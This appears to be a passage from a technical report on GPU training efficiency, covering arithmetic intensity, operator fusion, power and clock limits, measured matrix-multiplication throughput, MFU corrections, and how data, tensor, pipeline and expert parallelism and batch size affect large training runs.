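Multiplying two N×N matrices takes 2N³ FLOPs. The chip reads two matrices and writes one, moving 3N² numbers, or 6N² bytes in BF16. The intensity is 2N³ ÷ 6N², or N/3 FLOPs per byte. It grows with N because the chip uses each number it fetches N times. To reach the ridge point, N has to be about 890 on an H100 and 840 on a B200.

With N = 4,096, the H100 needs at least 0.139 milliseconds to do the arithmetic and 0.030 milliseconds to move the data, so the multiplication is compute-bound. With N = 512, it needs at least 0.27 microseconds for the arithmetic and 0.47 microseconds for the data, so even a perfect kernel would reach only 58 percent of peak unless the matrices were already in the chip's cache from an earlier operation.

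The matrices in a language model are rarely square. If a batch of M tokens passes through a K×N weight matrix in BF16, the intensity is

1 ÷ (1/M + 1/K + 1/N)

so the smallest of the three dimensions matters most. With 128 tokens and a 4,096×4,096 weight matrix, the intensity is about 120 and the H100 cannot exceed 41 percent of peak. A mixture-of-experts model can run into this limit because it divides its tokens among many experts, and decode is an extreme case, with one token per conversation.

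Narrower number formats make more multiplications memory-bound. A GB300 has a 4-bit peak of 15,000 TFLOP/s, but its memory bandwidth is roughly 8 terabytes per second in every format, so its 4-bit ridge point is near 1,900 FLOP per byte. With 4-bit inputs and 16-bit results, multiplying two N×N matrices has an intensity of 2N/3, so N has to be about 2,800 to reach the ridge point. In BF16 on the same chip, N has to be about 940.

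Normalization rescales the numbers that represent a token so that they have a standard average size. For each number, the chip reads two bytes, writes two bytes and does perhaps eight FLOPs, an intensity of 2. Larger inputs don't raise the intensity, because the arithmetic and the data grow together. At 3.35 terabytes per second, the chip can therefore reach only 6.7 TFLOP/s, or 0.7 percent of the H100's peak. That peak is for the tensor cores, which normalization doesn't use, but normalization is also memory-bound on the general-purpose units where it runs. Their 32-bit peak is 66.9 TFLOP/s, according to *peak flops*, which gives them a ridge point of 20, ten times normalization's intensity.

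How long normalization takes relative to matrix multiplication depends on the model's width. At the width of Llama 3 405B, normalizing 16,384 tokens takes at least 0.32 milliseconds, while multiplying them by one 16,384×16,384 weight matrix takes 8.9 milliseconds. Normalization thus takes 3.6 percent as long as the multiplication, though it uses only about 0.02 percent as many FLOPs. In a model one-sixteenth as wide, normalization is 16 times as fast and the multiplication is 256 times as fast, so normalization takes 58 percent as long as the multiplication.

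### Operator fusion

BERT-large is a model of that smaller width, with 1,024 numbers per token. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) timed the training of one of its layers on a V100 GPU. Matrix multiplication took 61 percent of the time. Normalization and similar operations took 25.5 percent but accounted for only 0.17 percent of the FLOPs. Element-wise operations, such as adding a constant to every number, took the remaining 13.5 percent and accounted for 0.03 percent of the FLOPs.

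The main remedy is operator fusion, which combines several operations into one kernel. Suppose a program adds a constant to every number in a large table, applies a simple function to the results and then sets some of them to zero at random. Three separate kernels would each read the whole table from memory and write it back. A fused kernel reads each number once, does all three steps on the chip, and writes the result once. It does the same arithmetic but moves a third of the data, so it can run three times as fast. It also needs one kernel launch instead of three.

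A headroom figure depends on what counts as one operation. Each of the three separate kernels could run at its speed-of-light bound, with no headroom, and the sequence would still take three times as long as a single fused kernel.

Some operations are hard to fuse. Ivanov and colleagues combined neighboring operations only if they looped over the data in compatible ways, and they merged little more than simple scaling into the matrix multiplications. Their layer ran 1.30 times as fast as in general-purpose software such as PyTorch, and the whole model 1.19 times as fast. The speedup over DeepSpeed, which already had a hand-tuned version of BERT, was a factor of 1.08. Eliminating all non-multiplication time would have made the layer 1.64 times as fast. Some of the gain also came from the order in which the program laid out matrices in memory, which made some multiplications up to 52 percent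 faster.

Later kernels combine more operations. Nvidia's current matrix multiplication kernels can apply follow-up operations to each piece of the result before it leaves the chip, and FlashAttention does the whole attention step in one kernel.

FLOP utilization is useless for judging a memory-bound kernel, since a perfect normalization kernel would score below 1 percent. Ivanov and colleagues use a measure called memory usage efficiency instead:

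(fewest bytes possible ÷ bytes actually moved) × (achieved bandwidth ÷ peak bandwidth)

A kernel that runs the memory at 90 percent of its peak speed but moves twice as much data as necessary scores 45 percent.

### Data that does not fit on the chip

The calculation for square matrices assumed that the chip reads each input from main memory only once. That would be easy if both matrices fit on the chip, but on-chip memory is small. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) reports that each of a B200's 148 processing blocks has 256 kilobytes of memory for tensor core results. That is enough for 65,536 running sums of 32 bits, or a 256×256 tile of the result.

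To compute a tile with T rows and T columns, a processing block needs T full rows of one input matrix and T full columns of the other. It reads 2TN numbers, or 4TN bytes in BF16, and performs 2T²N FLOPs. Ignoring writes of the result, the intensity is T/2 FLOPs per byte, regardless of matrix size. For a 256×256 tile it is 128, less than half of the B200's ridge point, so the chip could not exceed 46 percent of peak if every block fetched its own inputs from main memory.

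Kernels avoid this by having the blocks work on neighboring tiles at the same time, so one fetch from main memory serves many blocks. Together, the 148 blocks can hold a region of the result about 3,100 numbers on a side, which raises the intensity to about 1,550. A large multiplication can therefore be compute-bound, but only if the software coordinates the blocks well.

Some operations have to read the same data from memory twice, however well the work is coordinated. One example is gradient clipping, a training step that scales down all the gradients when they are too large overall. The chip has to read every gradient to find the overall size before it can scale any of them. Gigabytes of gradients don't fit in on-chip memory, so the chip has to read them all again to scale them. The minimum is therefore two reads and one write per gradient, and a time bound that counts only one read and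 one write is too short by a third.

The Orojenesis analysis (Huang et al., 2024) calculates the least data an operation must move for a given amount of on-chip memory. Lin and colleagues used it to derive their own bounds, and report that the simple roofline can greatly overestimate the achievable speed of operations with little data reuse. A kernel running at 70 percent of the simple bound may already be as fast as the chip allows.

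### Power and clock speed

Compute-bound kernels are limited instead by reduced clock speed, which held the H100 to at most 74 percent of its peak in the test by Pedersen and colleagues. Transistors use energy each time they switch, and a large matrix multiplication keeps more of them switching than almost any other program, so the chip soon reaches its power limit and lowers its clock speed. In a presentation on power management in high-performance computing, Scrbak also cites a limit on electrical current and points out that performance models usually assume a fixed clock despite these limits.

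The advertised peak also depends on power. In 2024, SemiAnalysis listed three versions of Nvidia's Blackwell GPU with different power levels. The 700-watt B100 had a BF16 peak of 1,750 TFLOP/s, the higher-powered B200 had 2,250, and the liquid-cooled GB200 had 2,500.

Even the numbers in the matrices affect the speed. In 2022, Horace He multiplied 8,192×8,192 matrices on a GPU with Nvidia's standard library and measured 258 TFLOP/s. The test program that came with CUTLASS, another Nvidia library, reported 288 TFLOP/s at the same size. *Strangely, Matrix Multiplications on GPUs Run Faster When Given "Predictable" Data!* attributes the gap to the different kinds of numbers the two programs put in their matrices. Predictable data makes fewer transistors switch, so the chip uses less power and keeps a higher clock. A benchmark with predictable inputs can therefore overstate a kernel's speed on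 real data by about 10 percent.

*Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) measured the power draw of B200 and B300 GPUs running image models. ViT-Large, which consists mostly of a few large matrix multiplications, drew 97 percent of the B200's 1,000-watt limit and 95 percent of the B300's 1,100-watt limit. That close to the limit, a better kernel has to use less energy per FLOP to do more work per second, for example by moving less data.

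Memory-bound kernels are much less sensitive to clock speed. *AutoMegaKernel* reports that holding the GPUs at full clock speed changed the share of measured bandwidth its kernels reached by less than one percentage point.

Some speed-of-light bounds allow for a lower clock. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) assumes an H100 running at 1,500 megahertz and reduces its 16-bit peak from 989 to 750 TFLOP/s. The reduction seems slightly too large. It scales the peak by 1,500/1,980, but 1,980 megahertz is the maximum for the chip's general-purpose units. Pedersen and colleagues give a maximum of 1,830 megahertz for the tensor cores in this format, which would make the bound 811 TFLOP/s. If they are right, a kernel could exceed the paper's bound by 8 percent.

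### Padding, idle blocks and start-up time

The zeros that kernels add to fill out their last tiles cost more for some matrix sizes than for others. Engineers call this waste tile quantization. A result with M rows and N columns, in tiles of T₁ by T₂, costs as much as one with

⌈M/T₁⌉ × T₁ rows and ⌈N/T₂⌉ × T₂ columns

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. One of Nvidia's H100 kernels uses tiles of 256 by 160. A 4,096×4,096 result fills 16 tiles exactly in one direction but needs 26 in the other, which pads it to 4,160 and adds 1.6 percent to the arithmetic. With a 384×384 result, the same tiles cover 512×480 and add 67 percent.

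Pedersen and colleagues found an average overhead of 2 to 3 percent for sizes of 4,096 and above that are multiples of 128. For other large sizes the average was about 5 percent, and below 512 the overhead could exceed 50 percent. Newer kernels group tiles into clusters, which can add further padding when the number of tiles isn't a multiple of the cluster size.

The tiles also have to divide well among the processing blocks. The 4,096×4,096 result makes 416 tiles of 256 by 160, and the H100 has 132 blocks. After three rounds only 20 tiles remain, so 112 blocks are idle in the fourth round and the average block is busy 79 percent of the time. Tiles of 128 by 256 need no padding, and there are 512 of them, which keeps the blocks busy 97 percent of the time. Nvidia's library chooses a tile size for each multiplication by rules of thumb, and a poor choice can waste more time than padding does.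 Some kernels avoid the problem by splitting the last tiles among several blocks.

Each kernel also takes time to start and finish. The tensor cores can't begin until the first inputs arrive, and at the end they wait while the last results go out to memory. Launching the kernel typically adds another few microseconds. If these delays totaled 5 microseconds and didn't overlap with other work, the 4,096×4,096 multiplication could reach 97 percent of peak, but the 512×512 one would reach only 5 percent.

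Such gaps may explain why, in tests by Zand and colleagues, the B300 ran ConvNeXt, an image model made up of many small operations, at less than a fifth of the speed of the older B200. The B300 drew only 36 percent of its power limit, so it must have been idle much of the time. The input images were already in GPU memory, so slow loading could not be the cause. Either the launches took too long or Nvidia's library had poorly tuned kernels for the new chip, and the experiment could not show which. Zand and colleagues propose removing the launch delays by recording and replaying the whole sequence of kernels. If the B300 were still slow, the kernels would be the cause.

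### The fastest multiplications anyone has measured

The combined effect of clock speed, padding and start-up time is hard to calculate, so engineers measure it. Stas Bekman, who maintains an open handbook on machine learning engineering, tested many matrix shapes to find the fastest BF16 multiplication on an H100. The fastest ran at 794.5 TFLOP/s, 80 percent of the advertised peak. He calls this the maximum achievable matrix multiplication speed.

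*Democratizing AI* (2025), a paper on training language models on supercomputers, gives similar measurements for other chips. An A100 reached 280 TFLOP/s on 32,768 × 32,768 matrices. One die of the two-die AMD chip in the Frontier supercomputer reached 125 TFLOP/s. For the GH200, which contains a GPU of the H100's generation, the paper cites 813 TFLOP/s from an Nvidia guide.

Measurements for Blackwell chips are scarcer. NVIDIA's *GEMM Profiling Tutorial* timed all the weight multiplications in one layer of a 5-billion-parameter model on a B300. In BF16, the forward and backward passes together performed 19.17 trillion FLOPs in 12.76 milliseconds, or about 1,500 TFLOP/s. The smallest multiplication in the forward pass had the highest rate, about 1,735 TFLOP/s, perhaps because the test ended before the chip had fully lowered its clock. Pedersen and colleagues ran 16-bit multiplications on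 a GB200 for 50 minutes, and the chip's counters showed a utilization of only about 55 percent.

| Chip and test | Advertised 16-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | Measured (TFLOP/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, large square matrices | 312 | 280 | 90% |
| AMD chip in Frontier, one die | 191.5 | 125 | 65% |
| H100, best of many shapes | 989 | 794.5 | 80% |
| GH200, Nvidia guide | 989 | 813 | 82% |
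| B300, fastest forward multiplication | 2,250 | 1,735 | 77% |
| B300, whole layer | 2,250 | 1,500 | 67% |
| GB200, 50 minutes | 2,500 | about 1,375 | about 55% |

Unlike Bekman's figures, the Blackwell figures don't come from a search for the maximum, so the true limit may be higher, and there is some evidence that it is. With 8-bit numbers (MXFP8), the weight multiplications in the tutorial ran at about 2,130 TFLOP/s, including the time to convert the numbers. Nvidia's training test of Llama 3.1 405B on GB300s averaged 2,522 TFLOP/s in FP8 over entire training steps. That model has much larger matrices, and the GB300 has a somewhat higher peak. For now, roughly 65 to 80 percent of the 16-bit peak seems a reasonable estimate for Blackwell over short periods, with less certainty about long ones.

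Narrower formats fall further short of their peaks. On the GB200, Pedersen and colleagues found that multiplications ran 1.8 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16 and 3.4 times as fast in NVFP4, compared with theoretical speedups of 2 and 4. In the tutorial, the speedups on the B300 were almost the same, 1.8 and 3.5, excluding the time to convert the inputs. But the GB300's advertised 4-bit peak is six times its 16-bit peak, so the test did not achieve most of the newer chip's extra 4-bit speed. With conversion included, NVFP4 was only twice as fast as BF16.

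Measured maxima depend on the method. Bekman reports the fastest result, while *gpu_benchmark*, a variant of his test by the developer mag-, takes the median of 100 repetitions and clears the chip's cache before each one. Developers also can't choose a real model's matrix shapes for speed alone. AMD now publishes two separate figures, according to *Posts by Evan Masters*, the summary page of Masters's articles for the company. One is the highest sustained speed over a range of matrix sizes. The other, introduced in October 2026, is the average over a representative set of sizes fixed before the test. The average is a better guide to a typical program's speed, while the maximum is the better limit for measuring headroom.

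### Utilization as a share of the achievable speed

A program's utilization is higher when measured against the achievable speed instead of the advertised peak. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data, reports an average of 558 TFLOP/s per GPU for 6.9-billion-parameter models on 128 H100s. That is 56 percent of the advertised peak and 70 percent of Bekman's achievable speed of 794.5 TFLOP/s. The training could become 1.8 times as fast if the advertised peak were the limit, but only 1.4 times as fast if the limit is the achievable speed.

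The paper calls both percentages MFU, but its count of about 8.3 FLOPs per parameter per token includes repeated work. If only the 6 FLOPs of useful work are counted, the speed was about 402 TFLOP/s, which is an MFU of 41 percent, or 51 percent of the achievable speed. Running the same arithmetic at the highest achievable speed would have made the runs 1.4 times as fast. Separately, avoiding the repeated work could have sped them up by up to another factor of 1.4, if enough memory had been available.

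The same correction applies to the production runs. Meta's 400 TFLOP/s for Llama 3 405B was 50 percent of what an H100 can achieve, which reduces the headroom from a factor of 2.5 to 2.0. Beam's 473 TFLOP/s was 27 to 32 percent of the two B300 figures in the table, which reduces its headroom from 4.8 to between 3.2 and 3.7. These limits are for a program that only multiplies matrices, so the real limits are lower.

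The achievable speed is also a good test of unusually high claims. *Litespark Technical Report* (Dade and Rahat, 2025) reports that Mindbeam AI's Litespark training software reached an MFU of 89 percent, or 888 TFLOP/s per GPU, on a 3-billion-parameter model using eight H200s. An H200 has the same BF16 peak as an H100. If that figure is right, Litespark trains a complete model at higher throughput than anyone in the table has achieved with isolated multiplications on a chip with that peak.

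Part of the excess comes from counting unnecessary attention FLOPs. The reported speed corresponds to 16.16 billion FLOPs per token. This matches the total calculated from the model's dimensions, 13.34 billion for the parameters plus 2.82 billion for attention, if every token attends to all 4,096 positions in its text. In a Llama model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so about half of the attention FLOPs are unnecessary. If those are left out, the same number of tokens per second corresponds to 811 TFLOP/s, or 82 percent of peak.

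Even 811 is hard to believe. It almost equals the 813 that Nvidia measured for multiplication alone, which would leave almost no time for normalization, updating the weights or communication between the eight GPUs. It would also require an average clock of at least 1,500 megahertz, even if the tensor cores were active in every cycle, but Pedersen and colleagues measured an average of 1,352 on their H100. Chips and cooling vary, so the figure is not impossible.

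The report's energy figures make it less credible. Training the 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens would take eight GPUs about 316 hours at the reported speed, and the report lists 0.79 megawatt-hours of energy use. That is 313 watts per GPU, less than half of an H200's 700-watt limit, though running at that speed should bring the chip close to the limit. For a 30-billion-parameter model on 256 GPUs, the same calculation gives 1,662 watts per GPU, more than twice the limit. At least some of the speed or energy measurements must be wrong.

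In tests by Harvard's Kempner Institute, the best MFU for Llama-type models was 57.8 percent on one H200 and 44.4 percent on eight. Those runs recomputed the entire forward pass, so the single GPU was probably executing about 77 percent of its peak FLOPs. That is close to the measured maximum for matrix multiplication. It suggests that software that avoids recomputation could get well above 60 percent MFU on a single chip, but it doesn't make 89 percent plausible.

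Litespark's results also show that utilization in a larger system can depend little on the single-chip limit. Its MFU for the 3-billion-parameter model was 18 percent on 128 GPUs and 6 percent on 256. The total batch stayed at 256 texts, so each GPU's share per step fell from 32 texts on 8 GPUs to one on 256, while each GPU still had to exchange gradients with all the others.

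## What is lost when training is spread over thousands of chips?

A single chip has too little memory to train a large model, and would take too long even if it had enough. During training, each parameter typically takes up about 16 bytes: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for a 32-bit copy of the weight and two running averages used in the update step. For Llama 3 405B, this is 6.5 terabytes, which would fill 81 H100s before they stored any intermediate results. One H100 with unlimited memory would need about 3,000 years to do the arithmetic at the 400 TFLOP/s that Meta reached.

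Chips that share the work have to exchange results, and the links between them are much slower than a chip's own memory. A GB300 reads its memory at roughly 8 terabytes per second. Fan and colleagues give 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) per GPU for NVLink, the connection among the 72 GPUs in a rack, and a nominal 100 GB/s for the network between racks. A transfer adds little time if it finishes while the chip is busy with other arithmetic, an arrangement engineers call overlap. Otherwise the chip sits idle, and how often that happens depends on how the engineers divide the work.

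### Data parallelism and full sharding

In data parallelism, every GPU holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch (the set of tokens processed between two weight updates). The GPUs must sum their gradients before each update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) show in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that this sum requires each of n GPUs to receive at least 2(n − 1)/n numbers per parameter, or about two when n is large.

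This traffic doesn't depend on how many tokens each GPU processes. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 16-bit gradients, it is 32 GB per step, which takes 0.32 seconds to send if all of it crosses 100 GB/s links. The exchange can overlap with the backward pass, which produces the gradients one layer at a time. At 1 PFLOP/s, the backward pass for 16,384 tokens takes 0.52 seconds, long enough to hide the exchange. The backward pass for 4,096 tokens takes only 0.13 seconds, so the GPU waits at least 0.19 seconds in a step with only 0.20 seconds of arithmetic.

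Ordinary data parallelism also requires the whole model to fit on one GPU. Fully sharded data parallelism removes that requirement by permanently storing only a fraction of every weight matrix on each GPU. In both the forward and backward passes, each GPU collects the missing pieces from the others just before it needs them and discards them afterward. It then sends its gradients to the GPUs that store the corresponding weights. This produces 1.5 times the traffic of ordinary data parallelism, and the traffic recurs for every microbatch, one of the smaller portions into which engineers often split a GPU's share of the batch to save memory.

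### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices across several GPUs, which process the same tokens and each compute part of every layer. The GPUs must then combine their partial results inside every layer, for every microbatch. These transfers are hard to overlap with computation because the GPUs can't send a result before computing it, and the next operation can't start without the combined result.

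Suppose eight GPUs process 8,192 tokens through a block of two weight matrices, 16,384 by 65,536 and 65,536 by 16,384, which are split between them. The traffic formula of Fan and colleagues gives about 0.94 gigabytes exchanged per GPU over the forward and backward passes. Each GPU's arithmetic takes 13.2 milliseconds at 1 PFLOP/s. If the exchange does not overlap with the arithmetic, it takes up 7 percent of the total time over NVLink (1.0 milliseconds) and 42 percent over the network between racks (9.4 milliseconds).

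Splitting the block over 64 GPUs cuts the arithmetic to 1.6 milliseconds per GPU, but the exchange takes slightly longer than before, at 1.2 milliseconds. The exchange then takes 42 percent of the time, even over NVLink. The matrices on each GPU also become narrower, which lowers their arithmetic intensity. For both reasons, engineers usually keep tensor parallelism within a group of GPUs joined by NVLink.

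### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism divides the model by depth. With eight stages, the first GPU might hold the first eighth of the layers, the second GPU the next eighth, and so on. The GPUs only send token data across the boundaries between stages, so traffic is low. But the layers must run in order, so if the whole batch went through at once, only one stage would be working at any moment.

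The usual remedy is to send the batch through in microbatches, so that the second stage can work on the first microbatch while the first stage works on the second. The last stage still waits while the first microbatch passes through the p − 1 stages before it. It then has m microbatches of work to do. The backward pass repeats the pattern in reverse, so the idle fraction is

(p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

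With eight pipeline stages, GPUs are idle 47 percent of the time with 8 microbatches, 18 percent with 32 and 10 percent with 64. More microbatches reduce the idle time, but if the batch size is fixed, each one is smaller. Each GPU must then read its weights from memory more often for the same amount of arithmetic, and its matrix multiplications may become memory-bound.

An interleaved schedule avoids part of this trade-off by giving each GPU several separate groups of layers, so that each microbatch passes through the GPUs several times. With i groups per GPU, the idle fraction falls to (p − 1) ÷ (im + p − 1). For eight stages, 32 microbatches and four groups, this is 5 percent, but the GPUs send about four times as much data between stages.

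A newer method, which Qi and colleagues published in 2024, can remove the idle time altogether. The earlier stages need only the gradients of the token data, so a GPU can compute the gradients of its own weights later, when it would otherwise be idle. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, the method needs at least 2p − 1 microbatches and about twice the memory of an interleaved schedule.

These formulas all assume that every stage takes the same amount of time. In practice, some layers take longer to compute than others, and the slowest stage limits the speed of the whole pipeline.

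### Expert parallelism

Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs. Their matrices stay whole, but tokens have to travel to their experts and back. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* puts the amount each GPU sends, in each direction, at

T × K × h × (E − 1)/E

numbers per layer, where T is the number of tokens on the GPU, K the number of experts per token, h the size of a token's representation and E the number of GPUs sharing the experts. The amount hardly grows once E is large. The time can still rise steeply, because a larger group may no longer fit within NVLink's reach.

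*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, gives a condition for hiding this traffic. In the forward pass, processing a token in one expert takes 6hd FLOPs, where d is the expert's inner width. Sending the token to the expert and returning the result moves 3h bytes, with one byte per number on the way there and two on the way back. The ratio is 2d, or 6,144 FLOPs per byte in the larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each GB/s of bandwidth is therefore enough to hide the traffic for about 6.1 TFLOP/s of arithmetic.

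At NVLink's 900 GB/s, a GPU could run at 5,500 TFLOP/s before its expert group's traffic slowed it down, which is above the GB300's FP8 peak of 5,000. At the 100 GB/s between racks, the limit would be only 614 TFLOP/s. An expert group that fits in one rack can therefore, in principle, hide all of its traffic behind computation, but one that spans racks usually can't. This is also why DeepSeek's engineers argue that more bandwidth brings little benefit once the traffic is hidden.

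Hiding the traffic takes careful programming. DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups, or waves. While a GPU computes one wave, it receives the tokens for the next and sends back the results of the previous one, all within a single kernel. For general inference work, this was 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions that kept transfers and arithmetic separate. The speedup reached 1.96 times for jobs with small batches, where there is less arithmetic to cover each transfer. The gain may differ in training, which adds a backward pass to the work measured in these inference tests.

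### Five schemes as one

Large runs combine several of these methods because the overhead of each grows as engineers rely on it more. Falcon-180B's training, for example, used 64 copies of the model, each split into 8 pipeline stages of 8 GPUs, for a total of 4,096 GPUs. When choosing a combination, engineers have usually treated each method as separate software with its own rules.

Generalized tensor parallelism, the method that Fan and colleagues developed at Nvidia, treats most of them as variations on one operation. Every linear layer multiplies a matrix of token data by a matrix of weights. Engineers can split the weights over t GPUs, the tokens over c GPUs, or both, using t × c GPUs in total. Either input can also be stored in still smaller pieces and gathered before the multiplication. Five common schemes are particular settings of these choices:

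| Scheme | Weights split over | Tokens split over | Gathered before multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 1 | all GPUs, in whole texts | nothing |
| Context parallelism | 1 | all GPUs, in parts of texts | nothing |
| Tensor parallelism | all GPUs | 1 | nothing |
| Tensor with sequence parallelism | all GPUs | 1 | token data |
| Fully sharded data parallelism | 1 | all GPUs | weights |

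Context parallelism is for texts too long for one GPU, and it requires GPUs to exchange data during attention. Sequence parallelism saves memory by removing duplicate token data from GPUs that share a weight matrix. Pipeline parallelism divides the list of layers rather than the layers themselves, so it isn't one of the five. The framework can be combined with both pipeline and expert parallelism.

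The common description makes it possible to calculate a good split. If transfers are limited only by bandwidth and none of them overlap with arithmetic, total transfer time is lowest when

t = √(1.2 × (h′/s) × (Bₜ/B꜀))

where h′ is the inner width of the block, s the number of tokens per GPU, and Bₜ and B꜀ the bandwidths within the groups that split the weights and the tokens. For an inner width of 65,536, 8,192 tokens per GPU and equal bandwidths, the best t is about 3. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro's experts, with an inner width of 3,072, it is below 1, so cutting the matrices would only add traffic. Narrow experts therefore favor gathering weights over tensor parallelism.

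### Scheduling each transfer separately

A GPU can start gathering weights before it needs them because, unlike the partial results in tensor parallelism, they don't depend on the preceding arithmetic. It has to start early enough to avoid waiting, but not so early that the weights take up memory that other data needs.

Earlier software usually gathered the weights for a whole block of layers together, so the block's first multiplication could not start until all of them had arrived. Fan and colleagues schedule each multiplication separately, so it waits only for its own weights. Just before it starts, the GPU requests the weights for a later multiplication. Ordinary weights travel over NVLink, so requesting them one multiplication ahead is early enough. Expert weights may come from other racks, so the GPU requests them a full mixture-of-experts block ahead. The software also merges the requests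 for all the experts that a GPU computes together, since every transfer has a fixed start-up overhead.

Whether there is enough arithmetic to cover a transfer depends on the ratio of the two times. Suppose an expert has a weight matrix with h × h′ entries and receives s tokens. The multiplication takes 2shh′ FLOPs. If r GPUs each store an equal share of the matrix and each entry takes b bytes, a GPU has to fetch b(1 − 1/r)hh′ bytes. With F for the achieved FLOP/s and B for the bandwidth in bytes per second,

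compute time ÷ transfer time = 2sB ÷ (b(1 − 1/r)F)

The ratio of arithmetic time to transfer time does not depend on the size of the matrix. With 4,096 tokens per expert, 2 bytes per entry, 8 GPUs, 1 PFLOP/s and a bandwidth of 700 GB/s, the ratio is about 3.3, so the transfer can finish while the arithmetic is still running. At the 100 GB/s between racks, the ratio would be 0.47, and the GPU would have to wait for the transfer unless it had other work to do.

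Faster kernels also make transfers harder to hide, because F is in the formula's denominator. In Fan and colleagues' tests, each DeepSeek-V4-Pro expert received 8,192 tokens, and four GPUs in different racks shared its 8-bit weights. At the 2,130 TFLOP/s that Nvidia's tutorial measured for 8-bit multiplication on a B300, the ratio is almost exactly 1. DeepSeek-V3's experts received 16,384 tokens each, which gives a ratio of about 2.

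This difference fits the measured gains. On 256 GPUs, the new scheduling was 1.25 times as fast as Nvidia's earlier fully sharded software on a half-depth version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but only 1.05 times as fast on DeepSeek-V3. PyTorch's fully sharded software came within 4 percent of the new scheduling on a shortened DeepSeek-V3. Careful scheduling seems to matter most when arithmetic and transfers take about equally long, because when arithmetic takes much longer, even simple scheduling can run most transfers at the same time as the arithmetic.

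### Scaling from 4,096 to 12,288 GPUs

In the largest tests, Fan and colleagues trained Nvidia's internal model with 2 trillion parameters, giving each GPU one text of 8,192 tokens per step. Speed per GPU was 1,079 TFLOP/s on 4,096 GPUs, 1,084 on 8,192 and 1,060 on 12,288. Tripling the number of GPUs reduced the speed of each by less than 2 percent. This is called a weak-scaling test because the batch grows with the cluster. It doesn't measure the loss already present at 4,096 GPUs.

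In a strong-scaling test, which keeps the batch size fixed, doubling the cluster from 6,144 to 12,288 GPUs lowered throughput per GPU from 1,156 to 1,060 TFLOP/s. The larger cluster still finished each step 1.83 times as fast.

On the half-depth DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 256 to 1,024 GPUs, generalized tensor parallelism was 1.27 to 1.31 times as fast as a tuned pipeline-parallel recipe with four stages and an interleaved schedule. The idle-time formula predicts a 4.5 percent loss for that schedule, but the first stage spent 29 percent of each step waiting or transferring data because the last stage had 20 percent more computing to do than the average stage. Generalized tensor parallelism has no stages to balance, though it spent 8 percent of each step waiting for weights and 5 percent waiting for gradients.

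The new method achieved this speedup while processing two texts at a time on each GPU and using 29 to 48 percent more memory than the pipeline. With one text at a time, it reached only 601 TFLOP/s per GPU, compared with the pipeline's 743. Each expert then receives 4,096 tokens, and the ratio of compute to transfer time drops to about one half. The advantage also narrowed from 26 to 16 percent when the batch grew from about 1,000 to 8,000 texts, because more microbatches reduce a pipeline's idle time. The shortened model may also exaggerate the imbalance, because a compute-heavy final layer accounts for a larger share of the work when there are fewer other layers.

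Training on very long texts brings back losses that the scheduling had removed. On 512 GPUs, the 2-trillion-parameter model ran at 1,258 TFLOP/s per GPU with texts of about 8,000 tokens, but at 883 with texts of a million tokens. Each of the longest texts was split across 128 GPUs in two racks, and those GPUs did almost no arithmetic while they exchanged attention data.

### Why the batch cannot keep growing

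The weak-scaling result depends on giving every new GPU its own text, which brought the batch to 101 million tokens at 12,288 GPUs. A batch that large keeps the chips busy but may waste much of their arithmetic.

Each step estimates the direction in which to adjust the weights from the tokens in the batch. More tokens make the estimate less noisy, which at first allows proportionally larger adjustments. Beyond some point the estimate is already good, and extra tokens add little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a 2018 formula by McCandlish and colleagues, in which the progress made in one step is

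maximum progress ÷ (1 + b₀/b)

where b is the batch size and b₀ is called the critical batch size. At the critical size, a step makes half the maximum progress. Doubling the batch again raises this to two thirds. Training then needs 25 percent fewer steps but 50 percent more tokens, so twice as many chips shorten the run by only a quarter.

MFU doesn't reflect this loss, because it counts every token as useful. Suppose a company doubles the number of GPUs in a 6,144-GPU run that is already at the critical batch size. If it also doubles the batch, MFU stays about the same and training becomes 1.33 times as fast. Keeping the batch fixed is clearly better, because training becomes 1.83 times as fast even if MFU falls by 8 percent, as it did in Nvidia's strong-scaling test.

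Estimates of the critical size vary. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a rule from Zhang and colleagues, who found that the critical size grows with the number of training tokens D as 22.91 × D^0.47. For the 23.8 trillion tokens of the Beam run, the rule gives 44 million, less than half the 101 million in Nvidia's largest test. A batch of 101 million would need a run of well over 100 trillion tokens. Both results are far outside the range in which the 2025 paper applied the rule, which was runs of 1 to 152 billion tokens.

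The critical batch size also increases as training proceeds, according to *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), so a batch that is wasteful in the first weeks may be efficient later. Laboratories can therefore start with a small batch and enlarge it during the run. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) cites evidence that larger training runs allow larger batches, mostly because they use more tokens, but warns that the largest feasible batch can be a poor choice.

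### How far training can scale

If the batch grows more slowly than the cluster, each chip gets less work per step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a training run must be before this becomes a serious problem. Their program searches the ways of dividing a run for the smallest cluster that could finish it in three months. On H100s in servers of eight, runs of up to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs keep utilization near what a single GPU can sustain. Beyond that size, utilization drops below 80 percent of that level. For mixture-of-experts models, the threshold is about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOPs.

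Training Llama 3 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 1/500 of the first threshold. Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil worked, lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, and estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, runs would reach the threshold a little over two years after Grok 4. Completing a run of that size in three months would take roughly 6 million H100s at the 400 TFLOP/s per chip of Meta's run.

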